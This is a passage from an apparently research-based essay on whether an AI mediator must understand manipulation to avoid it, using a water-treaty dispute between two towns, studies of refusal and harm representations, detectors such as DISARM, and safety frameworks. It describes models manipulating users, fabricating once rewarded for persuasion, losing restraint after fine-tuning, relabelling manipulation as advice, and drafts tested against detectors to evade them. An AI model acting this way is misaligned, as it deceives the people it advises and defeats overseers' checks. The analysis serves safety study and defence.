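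One exception shows that a generally capable model doesn't have to manipulate a lot, but it doesn't explain the pattern among the others. More capable models may be better at tactics that the judge could recognise, or their developers may have trained them harder to please users, which the benchmark counts as manipulation when it goes too far. GPT-4o served as both the judge and the simulated user, and it is older and weaker than the models at the top of the list. The judge also read the models' private reasoning, so a model that wrote down its strategy could score higher than one that followed the same strategy silently.

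When told to respect the user's autonomy and avoid emotional pressure, DeepSeek-V3.2 scored 1.41 points lower for encouraging dependence and 1.03 lower for emotional blackmail, while GPT-5.4's scores hardly changed. GPT-5.4's scores had also hardly changed when it was given added goals. *CogManip* didn't ask GPT-5.4 to manipulate as effectively as it could, so its ability to do so is only inferred from its general skill. The results therefore don't establish that it is able to manipulate but firmly disposed not to.

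A model's ability to manipulate is hard to measure separately from its willingness, because a model with strong restraint may refuse to take part in the test and score low whatever its ability. A developer that wants to know how well its AI mediator could manipulate people has to test a version that will cooperate, and keep that version away from the public. Even that version might perform below its ability.

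Some ways of increasing a model's ability to manipulate also change its willingness to do so. Wei and colleagues' prosecutor models, for example, fabricated more once their reward depended on persuasion. A developer that improves a mediator by rewarding it for signatures shouldn't assume that its willingness to manipulate will stay the same.

### Recognising harm and declining it inside a model

Language models' internal activity suggests that recognising a harmful request and refusing it are partly separate processes. In *LLMs Encode Harmfulness and Refusal Separately*, Zhao, Huang and colleagues (2025) recorded this activity at the end of the user's request and again just before the reply. They focused mainly on the models' mistakes, which were accepting harmful requests and refusing harmless ones.

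At the end of the request, the model's internal representations of harmful requests it accepted tended to resemble those of other harmful requests. Just before the reply, they resembled those of harmless requests it accepted. The first pattern seems to reflect how the model judges the request, and the second what it is about to do. A model could therefore register that a request was harmful and still answer it.

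Similar patterns can have a common cause, so the researchers also intervened on the model. After a harmless request, they added a question asking whether the request could cause harm, with instructions to answer "Certainly" if it could and "No" if it couldn't. The model normally answered "No". When the researchers steered it along the direction that represents harmfulness, it switched to "Certainly", as if it now classified the request as harmful. When they steered it along the refusal direction, it generally still answered "No". Without the added question, steering along either direction made the model refuse harmless requests, so refusals alone would not have distinguished the two.

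The internal signal of harm also changed very little in models that had lost their tendency to refuse. They apparently still recognised harmful requests but no longer acted on that recognition. This is close to what the argument about manipulation predicts, which is that someone can remove a disposition without removing the knowledge behind it.

*Faithful Latent Harm Monitors Work No Better Than the Model's Own Behaviour* (Mishra, Chatterjee and Maniyar, 2026) confirmed the separation in 15 models from four developers. It used requests that one model refused and another answered, and measured how closely each model's internal signal followed that model's own decisions. On this measure, a signal that is the same in every model scores 0, and a direct reading of a model's decision to refuse scored about 0.45. The internal signal scored 0.04 at the end of the request and 0.23 just before the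 reply.

But the recognition seems shallow. The researchers tested the signal on requests whose wording made harmful ones look innocent and harmless ones look alarming. A random harmful request scored higher than a random harmless one only 62 percent of the time, where guessing would give 50 percent. A simple program based on the words and word pairs in each request reached 75 percent. The program had more training examples, but giving the internal monitor the same number raised its result only to 65 percent.

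With the same number of false alarms, the signal also caught fewer harmful requests (23 percent) than the models' own refusals did (32 percent). The signal just before the reply caught 44 percent, but mostly because it detected the model's decision more sensitively. In many of the extra cases, the model had hedged or declined in unusual words, and the researchers' automatic check had counted the reply as an answer.

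The two papers report conflicting results on whether a monitor based on the internal signal outperforms Llama Guard 3, a separate safety classifier, on requests that come with a persuasive justification. Zhao and colleagues found that the monitor identified 75 percent of such requests in one model, compared with 17.8 percent for Llama Guard 3. Mishra and colleagues found that Llama Guard 3 did better in all 15 of their models, and that a persuasive justification still weakened the signal after more training examples were added. The later result deserves more weight because it covers more models and requests less similar to the monitor's training examples.

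Neither paper studied manipulation. Judging a user's request is also easier in one respect than judging one's own message, because a request for help with a crime usually contains something that reveals its purpose, while the mediator's remark about the nine days of water does not. If a model's internal representation of harm depends largely on wording, a similar representation of manipulation would fail in the cases that matter most to the towns.

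Researchers could keep a draft the same, vary the listener, and check whether the model's internal activity changes. They could then compare the drafts the model sends with those it withholds. A signal that changed with the listener's state, whether or not the model sent the draft, would indicate that the model recognizes manipulation separately from deciding to avoid it.

Recognizing manipulation does little to protect people if the model manipulates them anyway. *HARC* (2026) describes a training method that ties a model's harmfulness and refusal directions together, so that when it represents a request as harmful, it also tends to refuse it. Applied to manipulation, this would make a mediator more likely to withhold the riverbed photograph on the grounds that showing it would manipulate the negotiator. The mediator's restraint would then depend on how well it recognizes manipulation. If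 it couldn't tell a fitting fear from an inflated one, it would refuse to give useful warnings and would still frighten some people who were already frightened enough.

### Bullies and Machiavellians

People can also understand others well without being kind to them. In a well-known 1999 study, *Social Cognition and Bullying*, Jon Sutton, Peter Smith and John Swettenham read stories to 193 children aged 7 to 10 and asked what the characters thought and felt. The children who led the bullying scored higher than their followers, the victims and the children who defended victims. Many psychologists had previously thought that bullies lacked social understanding.

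This makes sense for a ringleader, who has to know which insult will hurt and which children will laugh. It also shows that understanding people doesn't by itself produce restraint. But the finding is a correlation in one group of children, and leading a gang may also teach a child about other people.

Studies of adults have mostly used questionnaires about Machiavellianism, a personality trait that involves a cynical view of people and a readiness to manipulate them. Respondents say, for example, whether they think it is wise to flatter important people. Researchers have generally found little or no link between people's scores and their skill at mind-reading, which psychologists test with stories or photographs of faces. Tünde Paal and Tamás Bereczkei, for instance, found none in 2007.

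The lack of a link between understanding people and approving of manipulating them suggests that many people have the ability to manipulate and don't use it, which supports the idea that ability and willingness are separate. It is not good evidence that manipulation doesn't depend on understanding people, because the questionnaires measure willingness to manipulate, and someone can be willing but bad at it. A better test would compare equally willing people to see whether those who understand others better get their way more often.

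Nearly all adults may also understand others well enough for simple manipulation like that of Janice's father. Differences in mind-reading might matter more for telling when an appeal to someone's feelings has gone too far. These studies didn't test that, because they compared mind-reading with bullying or with attitudes to manipulation. The argument that reliably avoiding manipulation requires a model of it concerns a different group, people who sincerely want to avoid manipulating others but read them badly. It implies that they will sometimes manipulate people anyway, and that others will notice before they do.

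## Whether understanding people better weakens the restraint

An AI needs a model of people to avoid manipulating them, since someone who reads people badly will sometimes manipulate them by accident. But an extremely accurate model might eventually undo that restraint. If an AI mediating between two councils could predict almost everything they would say and do, it might stop seeing any difference between persuading them and manipulating them. Its aim of avoiding manipulation would then no longer affect its plans.

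Byrnes made this argument in *Empowerment, corrigibility, etc. are simple abstractions (of a messed-up ontology)* (May 2026). He was looking for a definition of manipulation precise enough to build into the goals of a future brain-like AI, and came to doubt that a useful one exists. He offers no opinion on today's language models.

### Tracing a choice back to someone's will

Byrnes begins with how people ordinarily judge these cases. If a man lies to you about what a button does and you press it, we trace the result back through your action to his will and say it was really his doing. If you had known what the button did, we would have traced the result only as far as your own will. We assign blame in the same way, so we hold someone who tricks you into robbing a bank at least partly responsible for the robbery.

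Byrnes thinks people stop tracing causes when they reach a will because they picture the will as having no causes of its own. When we watch a woman reach for her coffee, we can't predict each movement of her arm, but we can predict that she will drink. We explain this by saying she wants coffee, and we treat the want as the first cause. Finding a cause for a want makes it feel less free. For example, when Byrnes thinks about the hormone that an empty stomach releases, he can feel a little like its puppet.

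People's wants have causes, and a mediator that predicts people well will represent many of them. If the lower town's negotiator signs, the mediator might trace her decision to a chart of the river's flow, and her trust in charts to her training as an engineer. It would find no point in this chain where the causes end and her will begins. The chain would look much the same if she signed because of the riverbed photograph. Byrnes compares the mediator to someone balancing a pile of rocks, who never wonders whether the rocks are expressing themselves.

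Finally, Byrnes expects a very capable AI to end up with accurate beliefs, and with goals based on the concepts it uses to understand the world. If the concept of manipulation makes sense only if people's wills are assumed to be uncaused, an AI that plans without that assumption will also plan without the concept.

People can have a mistaken intuition and still plan well, because they can plan without using it. The moon seems to follow Byrnes when he walks at night, but if he worked at NASA plotting routes to it, he would use physics and ignore the illusion. An AI that planned its conversations with an accurate model of people would likewise ignore its intuitive picture of them, including the part that was supposed to restrain it.

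### Relabelling manipulation as counsel

Byrnes's other argument doesn't depend on free will. He says people who learn how to change what others want generally use the skill, and call it counsel, inspiration or charismatic leadership. His example is the title of *How to Win Friends and Influence People*, which could have been worded as manipulating people into liking you. Both descriptions can fit the same conduct, and which one people choose depends partly on whether they approve of it.

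An AI could do the same if it wanted to avoid manipulation but strongly wanted something else. Byrnes imagines one that wants to follow social norms, avoid manipulating people and fill the world with paperclips. It gradually talks people into norms that favour paperclips and counts this as helpful advice. A mediator that wanted signatures could come to see the riverbed photograph as a vivid way of explaining drought.

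A book title is weak evidence, and many people who understand others well don't exploit them. The studies that found little or no link between mind-reading and Machiavellianism are some evidence against the idea that understanding people weakens restraint. But those studies compared ordinary adults, and the differences in how well they understand one another are far smaller than the gap Byrnes has in mind.

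The prosecutor models that Wei and colleagues trained are closer to what he describes, since they became worse at recognising fabrications as they learned to persuade. That looks like relabelling, but it came from rewarding the models for persuasion, not from an attempt to improve their understanding of jurors.

Researchers could test whether restraint is weakened by understanding people or by being rewarded for persuading them. They would train one copy of a model only to predict how listeners will react, and reward another for changing listeners' minds. Both copies would judge the same drafts before and after training, then hold conversations in which manipulation would help. If understanding is the problem, the first copy should become less consistent in its judgements or act on them less often. If only the second copy got worse, developers could improve a mediator's understanding of people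 without weakening its restraint, provided they didn't reward it for getting signatures.

### Whether minds need such a concept for themselves

In a comment on Byrnes's post, the alignment researcher John Wentworth argued that a natural concept of non-manipulation probably exists, because any general intelligence needs one for its own use. A general intelligence solves large problems by splitting them into smaller ones. Suppose one part of the mediator forecasts the river's flow and another drafts the treaty. The forecasting part could improve its forecast by rewriting the drafting part's goal so that both worked on the forecast, but then the treaty would not get drafted.

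A mind whose parts regularly manipulated one another could not solve complicated problems. Since Wentworth expects very capable AI to be possible, he concludes that there must be some way for the parts to cooperate without manipulation. He also guesses that different minds will tend to find the same way, but admits that his argument doesn't show what that way is.

Byrnes answered that human minds don't have such separate parts. In his example, someone with ten minutes to dry a wool sweater before going out doesn't put it in a hot dryer, which would shrink it, because the wish to look nice stays in the background. He compared this to looking at one corner of a painting while remaining aware of the rest. Wentworth objected that people do get absorbed in a subgoal and forget what it was for. Byrnes agreed, but said they usually notice afterwards that they missed what they really wanted, and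 learn from it. The only lesson he could draw for AI was that it should keep its supervisor's wishes in mind and learn from its lapses, which many people would have suggested anyway.

Another commenter thought this answer didn't refute Wentworth's point. A person who needs to buy food might tie a string around a finger as a reminder, but he won't seriously consider making himself vomit so that he will be hungrier later and buy more. People influence their future selves all the time, and something keeps most of the bad methods from even occurring to them.

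Minds might protect their parts without a concept of manipulation, though. Another suggestion in the discussion was that each part of a mind works on a simplified version of its problem. Someone planning a trip to the shop considers turning left at the lights, but doesn't consider brainwashing himself to want nothing except the shop. If minds protect their parts this way, they do it by leaving options out, much as a list of approved messages would.

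The parts of a mind also share a goal, which makes it fairly clear when one has interfered with another. For example, the forecasting part has gone wrong if there is no treaty. The two towns and their mediator share no such goal, and an AI could keep its own parts from interfering with one another while still interfering with the negotiator. Wentworth's argument therefore gives some reason to think a workable concept exists, but much less reason to expect an AI to apply it to people.

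### Concepts that are useful without being fundamental

One can also accept that every choice has causes and still find the concept of manipulation useful. Someone who tracked every molecule in a kettle of hot water would not need the concept of temperature, but the water could still scald them. Byrnes himself considers this comparison and credits it to Wentworth.

One commenter described deceptive manipulation without mentioning free will. One party tells another falsehoods or half-truths that predictably give her false beliefs, and she acts on those beliefs in a way that serves the first party's preferences. Like beliefs and preferences, most things that people successfully plan around aren't part of fundamental physics.

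Byrnes replied that he had discussed free will mainly as background. He wanted readers to see that we can't assume "manipulation" refers to something real, as we can with "sock" even without a mathematical definition. His case then rests largely on the failure of the particular definitions he reviews. This more modest position weakens the prediction that understanding people must undermine the concept of manipulation. If the concept doesn't depend on people's wills being uncaused, it can survive learning what causes their choices.

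Compatibilist philosophers hold that a choice can be free even though it has causes. On one common version, a choice is your own if it comes from your ability to respond to reasons. What matters is whether the negotiator would have chosen differently if her reasons had been different. Suppose the mediator makes these predictions:

| Message | Chance that she signs a good treaty | Chance that she signs a bad treaty |
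|---|---|---|
| Chart of the river's flow | 90% | 10% |
| Photograph of the dry riverbed | 90% | 85% |

If the treaty is good, both messages work equally well, and her signature has a complete causal explanation in either case. But she is responding to the treaty's merits after seeing the chart, and hardly at all after seeing the photograph. The mediator needs a good model of her to fill in the last column. On this account, understanding her better makes the distinction easier to draw, contrary to what Byrnes predicts.

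Byrnes is closer to this view than his argument suggests. As a commenter on his post pointed out, he has written elsewhere that the laws of physics determine a decision through the person's own deliberation, without bypassing it. The commenter called this a reinvention of compatibilism, and Byrnes replied that he had never meant to present it as original.

Changes to a person's values are harder for the compatibilist to explain. Byrnes imagines an AI that brainwashes him into deeply wanting to maximise paperclips, after which he carries out a clever plan to make them. He would respond well to any reason related to making paperclips, so his choices would pass the test in the table. To explain what went wrong, a compatibilist has to add something about how Byrnes came to have those values.

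Abram Demski, another alignment researcher, suggested an addition based on the philosopher Bas van Fraassen's "reflection principle". Under this principle, if you learned that your future self would give some claim a probability of 70 percent, you should give it 70 percent now. In symbols, *P*now(*A* | *P*later(*A*) = *p*) = *p*. There are exceptions, such as when your future self is drunk or has forgotten the facts. Demski calls a process of changing one's mind "legitimate" if it satisfies the principle. Many people refuse heroin even though they expect they would enjoy it and want more, because they don't regard that change as legitimate.

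The negotiator might similarly agree in advance to trust what she concludes after studying the chart, but not what she concludes in a panic. Byrnes thought "legitimate" was probably a more helpful word than "not manipulating". But he saw it as a label for a complicated mixture of human wishes, which he wouldn't know how to build into the AI he studies. Demski also expects a full account of legitimacy to be as complex as human values. Legitimacy could be complex and still coherent, however, and an AI that understood people better should be better able to learn it.

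### Explanation, manipulation and understanding

Perhaps one could distinguish explaining from manipulating by how well the listener understands the situation afterwards, regardless of what caused their choice. Armstrong argued in *How much can value learning be disentangled* (2019) that this seems to be the only difference between the two. An AI that wants to inform someone will simplify, leave out details, emphasise what helps and play down what would confuse. A clever manipulator does all of this too, and may do it without saying anything false.

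Armstrong objected that this answer depends entirely on the result of an influence, while people usually call an influence manipulative because of its means. Developers who reward an AI for producing understanding are rewarding it for putting people into a particular state of mind, which is close to rewarding manipulation.

A commenter asked whether a teacher who wants students to understand is therefore manipulating them, and added that teachers seem to measure understanding well enough. Armstrong replied that some religious groups do regard secular schooling as indoctrination, and that greater understanding tends to change people's values, for example by making them more individualistic and less respectful of tradition. He liked most of these changes but could see why others would object, and concluded that telling teaching from manipulation requires some values of one's own. His argument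 is convincing for a whole education, but it matters less for a table of river flows, which both councils can understand in the same way while wanting different things.

Better understanding can also lead someone to a worse choice, as when the mediator corrects the negotiator's estimate of the drought risk but keeps quiet about the lawsuit. Another commenter on Armstrong's post made the same point using a choice between two gambles. The commenter would count such selective honesty as manipulation if it was intentional.

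One could defend Armstrong's claim by saying that the negotiator now understands her situation less well, since she wrongly ranks the treaty above the lawsuit. But "understanding" then means grasping what matters to the choice, which depends on the person's options and what she wants.

This fits Armstrong's broader conclusion that nobody can define manipulation without drawing on human values, though doing so may not require a complete account of them. He thought developers could rule out extreme practices even if no sharp boundary exists. He also expected an AI with values close to ours to have less need to manipulate us.

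### Learning from people's verdicts

Developers could train an AI on people's verdicts about particular conversations instead of defining manipulation. Byrnes regards this as a different approach from the one he was looking for. Some commenters thought it would be good enough, and one argued that telling help from manipulation is a judgement call people can make. The AI could also report its own borderline cases. The mediator might tell the negotiator, "I favour this treaty, so I plan to describe its advantages first," and she could tell it not to.

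Another commenter doubted that this would restrain an AI with a strong goal of its own. Such an AI would look for methods that people wouldn't recognise as manipulation at the time, but would condemn if they saw the whole plan. For instance, it might steer the negotiator away from asking the question that would expose it. Consent doesn't fully solve the problem either, because some people who agree to coaching or therapy later feel manipulated.

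An AI could also change people's verdicts. Suppose people object to a message only if it is more than 2 points pushier than last month's on a 100-point scale. An AI that became 1 point pushier each month would never provoke an objection, and after five years it would be 60 points pushier. Judging its messages by the original standard would catch this. But that standard would also block changes people had good reasons to make, and it might not make sense in circumstances nobody had foreseen.

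Byrnes describes a dilemma in *Notes on technical alignment via human-like social drives* (July 2026). If an AI keeps learning from new verdicts, those verdicts may diverge from what its developers intended. If it stops, the old verdicts may lose their meaning as the world and the AI's ideas change. He finds both options uncomfortable but mostly prefers that the AI keep updating, as human societies do.

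He also became somewhat more hopeful. In May he had worried that an AI with a strong goal would slowly shift social norms towards that goal, even while trying to follow them. In the later post he considers the reply that an AI that cared about its effect on the world could notice this pattern and object to it. He concludes that he was wrong to treat the problem as unsolvable in principle, though norms could still shift this way if developers balanced the AI's motives badly. He doesn't withdraw his argument that the ordinary concept of manipulation is incoherent.

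One proposal would make it harder for an AI to benefit from changing a person's opinions. Before acting, the AI would predict what the person's future selves would think of the action, including her selves in futures where the AI did something else. It would go ahead only if they approved on the whole. A commenter on the May post attributed the proposal to the theory team at the Alignment Research Center (ARC), with low confidence about the details.

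Suppose the mediator is choosing among five ways to open a session, one of which is the photograph. Ninety percent of the negotiator's possible future selves who saw the photograph approve of its use, but only 10 percent of the others do. If all five openings count equally, average approval is 26 percent, and the mediator leaves the photograph out. If three of the five openings were similar photographs with the same effect, the average would rise to 58 percent. The result therefore depends on which openings the mediator counts and how much weight each one gets. The commenter acknowledged this difficulty. The proposal also relies on very good predictions of people, so a better model of people would support the restraint here.

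### When recognition isn't enough

If Byrnes is right, a mediator could have an excellent model of manipulation and still manipulate people. The earlier remark about the nine days of water manipulates the listener in 20 percent of cases, or 1 percent if the mediator sorts the cases with 95 percent accuracy and withholds the remark when it judges it manipulative. If the mediator then comes to regard half of the manipulative remarks it used to withhold as helpful advice, it will manipulate someone in 10.5 percent of cases. Making its original sorting perfect would reduce this only to 10 percent, whereas ending the relabelling would bring it back to 1 percent.

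The incoherence argument raises a problem for anyone who thinks a mediator needs a model of manipulation, though it doesn't show that the mediator could do without one. If there is no fact about which remarks manipulate, the model has nothing to represent, and "reliable avoidance" has no clear meaning. Anyone who thinks the model is necessary therefore has to specify what the mediator should track. It could be people's considered verdicts, or whether the negotiator's choice still depends on the merits of the treaty, and neither requires an uncaused will. A better model of people should help the mediator track either one, but its developers would still have to make sure that it acts on what it finds when doing so would lose it a signature.

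## What the argument implies for which AI capabilities to develop first

Differential development means speeding up protective technologies relative to dangerous ones, or choosing the order in which they arrive. AI that helps people settle disputes looks like a good candidate for speeding up. But if mediating takes much the same skills as manipulating, developers can't build an AI mediator long before an AI manipulator by choosing which skills to improve. They can still make other choices about order, such as which safeguards to build first and which uses to permit first.

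The philosopher Nick Bostrom coined the term "differential technological development" in 2002. Nielsen (2024), in *Notes on Differential Technological Development*, quotes his reasoning that people probably can't stop a technology with large commercial potential but can affect how fast it develops relative to others. Sandbrink, Hobbs and colleagues (2022), in *Differential technology development*, advise governments, companies and funders to delay technologies that increase a risk and advance those that reduce it. Sandberg, in *Differential Technology Development*, a chapter that draws on their paper, gives examples. Carbon capture makes fossil-fuel power stations less harmful, new encryption methods protect secrets from future quantum computers, and solar power replaces fossil fuels altogether. He also points out that vaccines could have been developed before long sea voyages, in which case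 they could have prevented the epidemics that European ships brought to the Americas.

### The hope that AI will help people agree

In Forethought's *AI Tools for Existential Security* (2025), Lizka Vaintrob and Owen Cotton-Barratt apply this thinking to AI. They hope that automated negotiation could help AI companies and nations find and commit to agreements that suit them all. If such tools arrive early enough, people could use them to agree on how to handle more dangerous AI.

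Forethought also notes that one organisation can often speed up a useful application alone, whereas delaying a dangerous one may require everyone's consent. If five organisations each have an independent 30 percent chance of funding an AI mediator, the chance that at least one does is 83 percent. The same arithmetic applies if five companies each have a 30 percent chance of building a dangerous system, so a delay would probably fail. Sandberg makes this point in general terms, and it is a good reason to prefer speeding up useful applications to delaying dangerous ones.

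However, this hope depends on AI becoming a useful mediator well before it becomes a dangerous manipulator. If skill with people were measured on a single scale, an AI might become a useful mediator at 60 and a dangerous manipulator at 80. Developers could then stop at 70, let governments use the mediators, and go further only once agreements were in place. But if the two skills are largely the same, both thresholds might be near 60, leaving no level at which an AI is useful as a mediator but not yet dangerous.

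The thresholds might even be reversed. AI models are already more persuasive than expert humans in text, but the models that Shen and colleagues tested were only slightly better than guesswork at predicting how much a particular person's beliefs would change. Moore and colleagues suggest that understanding what causes people's mental states matters less for persuasion in settings closer to ordinary conversation. If so, developers who held back their models' understanding of people would delay the careful mediator more than the crude persuader.

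Better understanding would still help someone who wanted to exploit people. *LLM Theory of Mind and Alignment* (2024) describes simulated negotiators that scored higher with each added level of reasoning about what the other side thinks, up to the fifth. A mediator could use this skill to find terms both towns prefer, but an advocate for the upper town could use it to get more of the water.

### Cooperative skills that also serve coercion

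Researchers in cooperative AI, a field that studies how AI could help people and machines work together, have known about this problem from the start. *Open Problems in Cooperative AI* (Dafoe et al., 2020) divides cooperation into understanding, communication, commitment and institutions, and describes a harmful use for each. Understanding people reveals their weaknesses. An agent that learns to send messages others will believe can also deceive them. One that can make credible promises can also make credible threats, and knowing how to design institutions can help someone make others obey.

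Commitment can hurt even people who mean no harm. If each town binds itself to demand 60 percent of the river before learning what the other has done, their demands total 120 percent and neither can back down.

Dafoe and colleagues nevertheless propose that large and widely shared gains in cooperative skill are good on balance. By definition, cooperation benefits those who take part, while gains in coercive skill tend to cancel out, as when two chess players both train hard and stay evenly matched. They add that larger cooperative groups have tended to outcompete smaller, parasitic ones in biological and cultural evolution.

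The chess comparison fits manipulation by AI poorly because the mediator may improve with every new model, while the lower town's negotiator won't. Giving each council its own AI adviser might restore the balance, but then each council has to know that its adviser isn't manipulating it. The advisers could also collude with the mediator. A commenter on *Cooperative AI*, an introduction by a staff member of the Cooperative AI Foundation, raised a similar worry, and the author replied that the foundation already funds research on collusion.

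Dafoe and colleagues also look for skills that favour cooperation over coercion. One candidate is "cheap talk", meaning messages that bind nobody and have no direct effect on payoffs, because a listener can ignore a channel that does her more harm than good. But she can only do this if she notices the harm, and most people in the experiment by Sabour and colleagues found even the manipulative assistants helpful.

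Hardware that verifies observations is a better candidate. A tamper-proof gauge on the river would make it harder to lie about the flow without helping anyone lie, but it wouldn't stop people from using a true reading to frighten others. Contracts that bind several parties may likewise be safer than commitments one party can make alone. The list also includes "trusted mediators", which *Towards a Theory of AI Personhood* (2025) repeats among the advances that favour honesty. Mediators who deserve the trust do favour honesty, but a mediator that people trust wrongly is well placed to manipulate them.

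Later work in the field has moved towards choosing which skills to develop. In the Cooperative AI Foundation's *New Directions in Cooperative AI* (2022), Jesse Clifton and Sammy Martin argued that the foundation should concentrate on skills that reliably improve social welfare, and that it needs rigorous measures to know whether it is succeeding. *Cooperative AI* accepts that the skills needed for cooperation are also those needed for deception and extortion, but argues that other developers are building these skills anyway, so the field should study them and promote their beneficial uses.

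This author prefers to define cooperative intelligence as an agent's ability to achieve its goals in ways that also promote social welfare. A mediator could have this ability in full and still exploit the lower town whenever that benefited it more, so progress on this measure wouldn't show that the mediator was safe. Another commenter suggested that the AI best suited to building trust probably can't also be the best at lying. If so, training for trustworthiness would reduce an AI's skill at lying as well as its willingness to lie. But Kowal and colleagues found that weakening GPT-4o's restraint was enough to make it argue for almost any harmful claim, which suggests that the restraint hadn't removed much of the skill.

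### Testing restraint before deployment

Developers can require a mediator to show restraint before it works on a real treaty. They would test it in disputes where manipulation would help it, and release it only if it didn't manipulate. This requirement doesn't change the order in which they develop its skills. It looks feasible because the experiments on instructions and training changed how readily models manipulated without first making them less capable.

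The main difficulty is that good conduct in one setting predicts little about conduct in another, and a client may be able to undo the AI's restraint. Sandberg describes a similar problem with locks that the US began adding to nuclear weapons in the 1960s to prevent unauthorised use. The military resented them, adopted them slowly, and may have deliberately set the codes to all zeros. He concludes that safety features often fail when designers add them late. An AI mediator with a "no guilt trips" setting that its client could switch off would have the same weakness.

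Sandberg also thinks technical fixes work best when people agree on what counts as success, but they don't agree on what counts as manipulation. Tests could start with conduct nearly everyone condemns, such as forging flow data. They could also check whether both councils can explain what the treaty gives them in a dry year. A mediator that passed might still use guilt skilfully, so passing would better justify trying it on a small dispute than using it for a 30-year treaty.

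### Detectors that work for the listener

A detector could also warn the people a mediator talks to. *DISARM-ing the Hidden Puppetmaster* reports an experiment in which 488 people sought advice from Google's Gemini 3.1 Flash Lite on everyday subjects. The model had a hidden harmful aim, such as steering someone who asked about money towards risky decisions. About half of the participants also used an interface called DISARM, which warned them after the third reply that the chatbot could be manipulative. DISARM then tagged suspect replies, and people could click to see the wording, the tactic and the motive it might serve.

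People's beliefs moved an average of 15.3 points out of 100 towards the model's aim without the interface and 3.3 points with it, a 78 percent reduction. The effect is large for a tool that gave no advice on how to respond. People still went along with the model in about 40 percent of their messages, and they challenged its claims about six times as often as its motives.

However, everyone in the experiment talked to a manipulative model, so it's unclear whether the warnings helped people resist manipulation or made them distrust whatever the chatbot said. Researchers could test this by attaching the same interface to an honest adviser, with a few false alarms, and checking whether people still learn from the adviser. The interface also revealed tactics and motives together, so the result doesn't show which mattered more.

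The warnings were accurate because the model chose its tactic before writing each reply and the interface read that plan, which a real manipulator wouldn't reveal. When the researchers tried to identify tactics from the text alone, two human annotators agreed only moderately, scoring 0.35 to 0.49 on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect agreement. An AI classifier's agreement with them was between 0.01 and 0.11. The experiment shows what good warnings could achieve, but nobody can yet produce them for an uncooperative system.

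A somewhat better detector could still raise too many false alarms. Suppose 5 percent of a mediator's messages are manipulative, and the detector flags 80 percent of those and 10 percent of the honest ones. Of 1,000 messages, it flags 40 manipulative ones and 95 honest ones, so only about 30 percent of its warnings are right. A council that believed every warning would discard a lot of good advice.

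A detector that scores text can also help a manipulator choose the most manipulative draft. DISARM's labels are less open to this misuse because they came from one model's own plan and can't score anyone else's messages. A detector good enough for general use would be open to it again. A manipulator who only wanted to avoid detection could also use a copy to test drafts. If the detector misses 20 percent of manipulative messages and its misses are independent, at least one of ten manipulative drafts will get through 89 percent of the time. Running the detector on a service that limits how many drafts each user can check would help, though a determined user could open more accounts.

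There is still a good case for first building tools that help listeners detect manipulation, because manipulators can already test their messages by watching how people react, while listeners have very little help.

### Choosing tasks and users

Developers could also favour tasks that require little understanding of people, such as physics and engineering rather than sales and marketing, as Shah suggested in a comment on Bensinger's transcript. For the two towns, such an AI would work on better flow forecasts and cheaper ways to save water, which might reduce the dispute without persuading anyone.

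Another commenter asked why companies would follow such a plan when they could use whatever gave the best results most cheaply. Shah replied that he and Garrabrant both knew about these incentives and probably agreed on how strong they were. Public money can sometimes change them. Sandberg notes that solar power was expensive at first, but the price of panels fell by about 20 percent each time the total number shipped doubled. Funders could support AI for engineering in the same way, but this would not slow the persuasive models that companies already sell or give the towns a mediator.

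Governments could instead limit who may use persuasive AI, and for what. Sandberg's survey of past bans suggests this would be difficult. Bans tend to work when a technology needs large, visible equipment, few people want it, and one authority decides. Persuasive AI runs on ordinary computers, many people want it, and many companies and governments are involved.

But a limit can be useful even if some people get around it. Nielsen compares bans to the locks on his house, which wouldn't stop a determined burglar but are still worth having. Sandberg gives the example of a 2006 American law that left online gambling itself legal but stopped banks and card companies from processing the payments, which kept the market small. A similar law might bar courts from enforcing any treaty negotiated through an AI mediator that one side had secretly paid for. This would protect the two towns fairly well,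 because they need a court to enforce their treaty, but it wouldn't prevent a covert campaign to frighten voters.

### How developers' safety frameworks treat manipulation

Google DeepMind and OpenAI made opposite choices about manipulation in 2025. In September, Google DeepMind added harmful manipulation to its Frontier Safety Framework, which sets levels of ability at which a model could cause severe harm without further safeguards. A model reaches the manipulation level if people could misuse it to change beliefs and behaviour substantially and systematically in high-stakes settings, and so probably cause severe harm. A model that reaches this level needs more safeguards, but its release isn't automatically blocked.

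OpenAI had rated its models on persuasion since 2023, alongside risks such as cyberattacks. In April 2025 it removed persuasion from the categories its Preparedness Framework tracks and said it would address the risk through the *Model Spec*, restrictions on political campaigning and lobbying, and investigations into misuse. Both companies revise their frameworks from time to time, so the 2025 versions illustrate two ways to approach the problem but may not reflect either company's current policy.

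If the two skills are largely shared, a model might reach Google DeepMind's threshold just by being an excellent mediator. The company could then use the threshold to decide when a model needs protection and close testing, but not to determine whether it manipulates people. OpenAI's approach fits the argument better because it focuses on what models do and how people use them. But a company that stops measuring ability may not notice how much damage a model could now do if its restraint lapsed. Measuring both ability and behavior, as Akbulut and colleagues did, would avoid this problem.

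| Policy | What it treats as the danger | Main weakness if the skills are shared |
|---|---|---|
| Google DeepMind's 2025 threshold | Ability that someone could misuse | A good mediator may cross it too |
| OpenAI's 2025 approach | Conduct and use | Growing ability may go unmeasured |
| Tests of restraint | Conduct | Restraint may not carry over to new settings |
| Detectors for listeners | Conduct | Manipulators can use them too |
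| Favouring tasks with little human modelling | Ability | It provides no mediator |
| Limits on who deploys persuasive AI | Use | Covert users ignore them |

### Three cases

If the argument holds fully, any AI that reliably avoids manipulating the people it advises already has much of the ability needed to manipulate them. Slowing the growth of that ability would therefore also delay trustworthy AI mediators. Developers should instead focus on testing whether a mediator refrains from manipulation, building tools that help listeners guard against it, and limiting how the mediator is used. These measures should be ready before anyone relies on a mediator for something important. Developers should also secure the mediator against theft, because anyone who stole it and removed its restraint would have a capable manipulator. A company that called its mediator safe because it knew little about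 people would be giving customers a reason not to hire it, since by this argument such a mediator could not reliably avoid manipulating them.

The argument might instead hold only for open-ended advice. Developers could then first release flow forecasts, treaty calculators and standard summaries that they had tested on people, and hold back open-ended mediators until the tests of restraint were good enough. The towns could settle part of their dispute in the meantime. Keeping the two kinds of tool separate would be hard, because companies often build narrow products on general models. A forecasting tool built this way could answer a councillor who asked whether to sign, so its developer would have to block such questions or build the tool from a narrower model.

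If the argument fails, a mediator without a model of manipulation could be designed to advise people freely and still reliably avoid manipulating them. Developers should then try to build that design first, and an ability threshold might separate safe mediators from dangerous ones much better than if the argument held. The benefit would depend on the design. If the mediator relied on fixed rules or indifferent aims, it might still understand people in detail, and someone could remove the rules or retrain it. If it relied on knowing little about people, it would be harder to turn into a precise manipulator, though other companies could still release crude persuaders.
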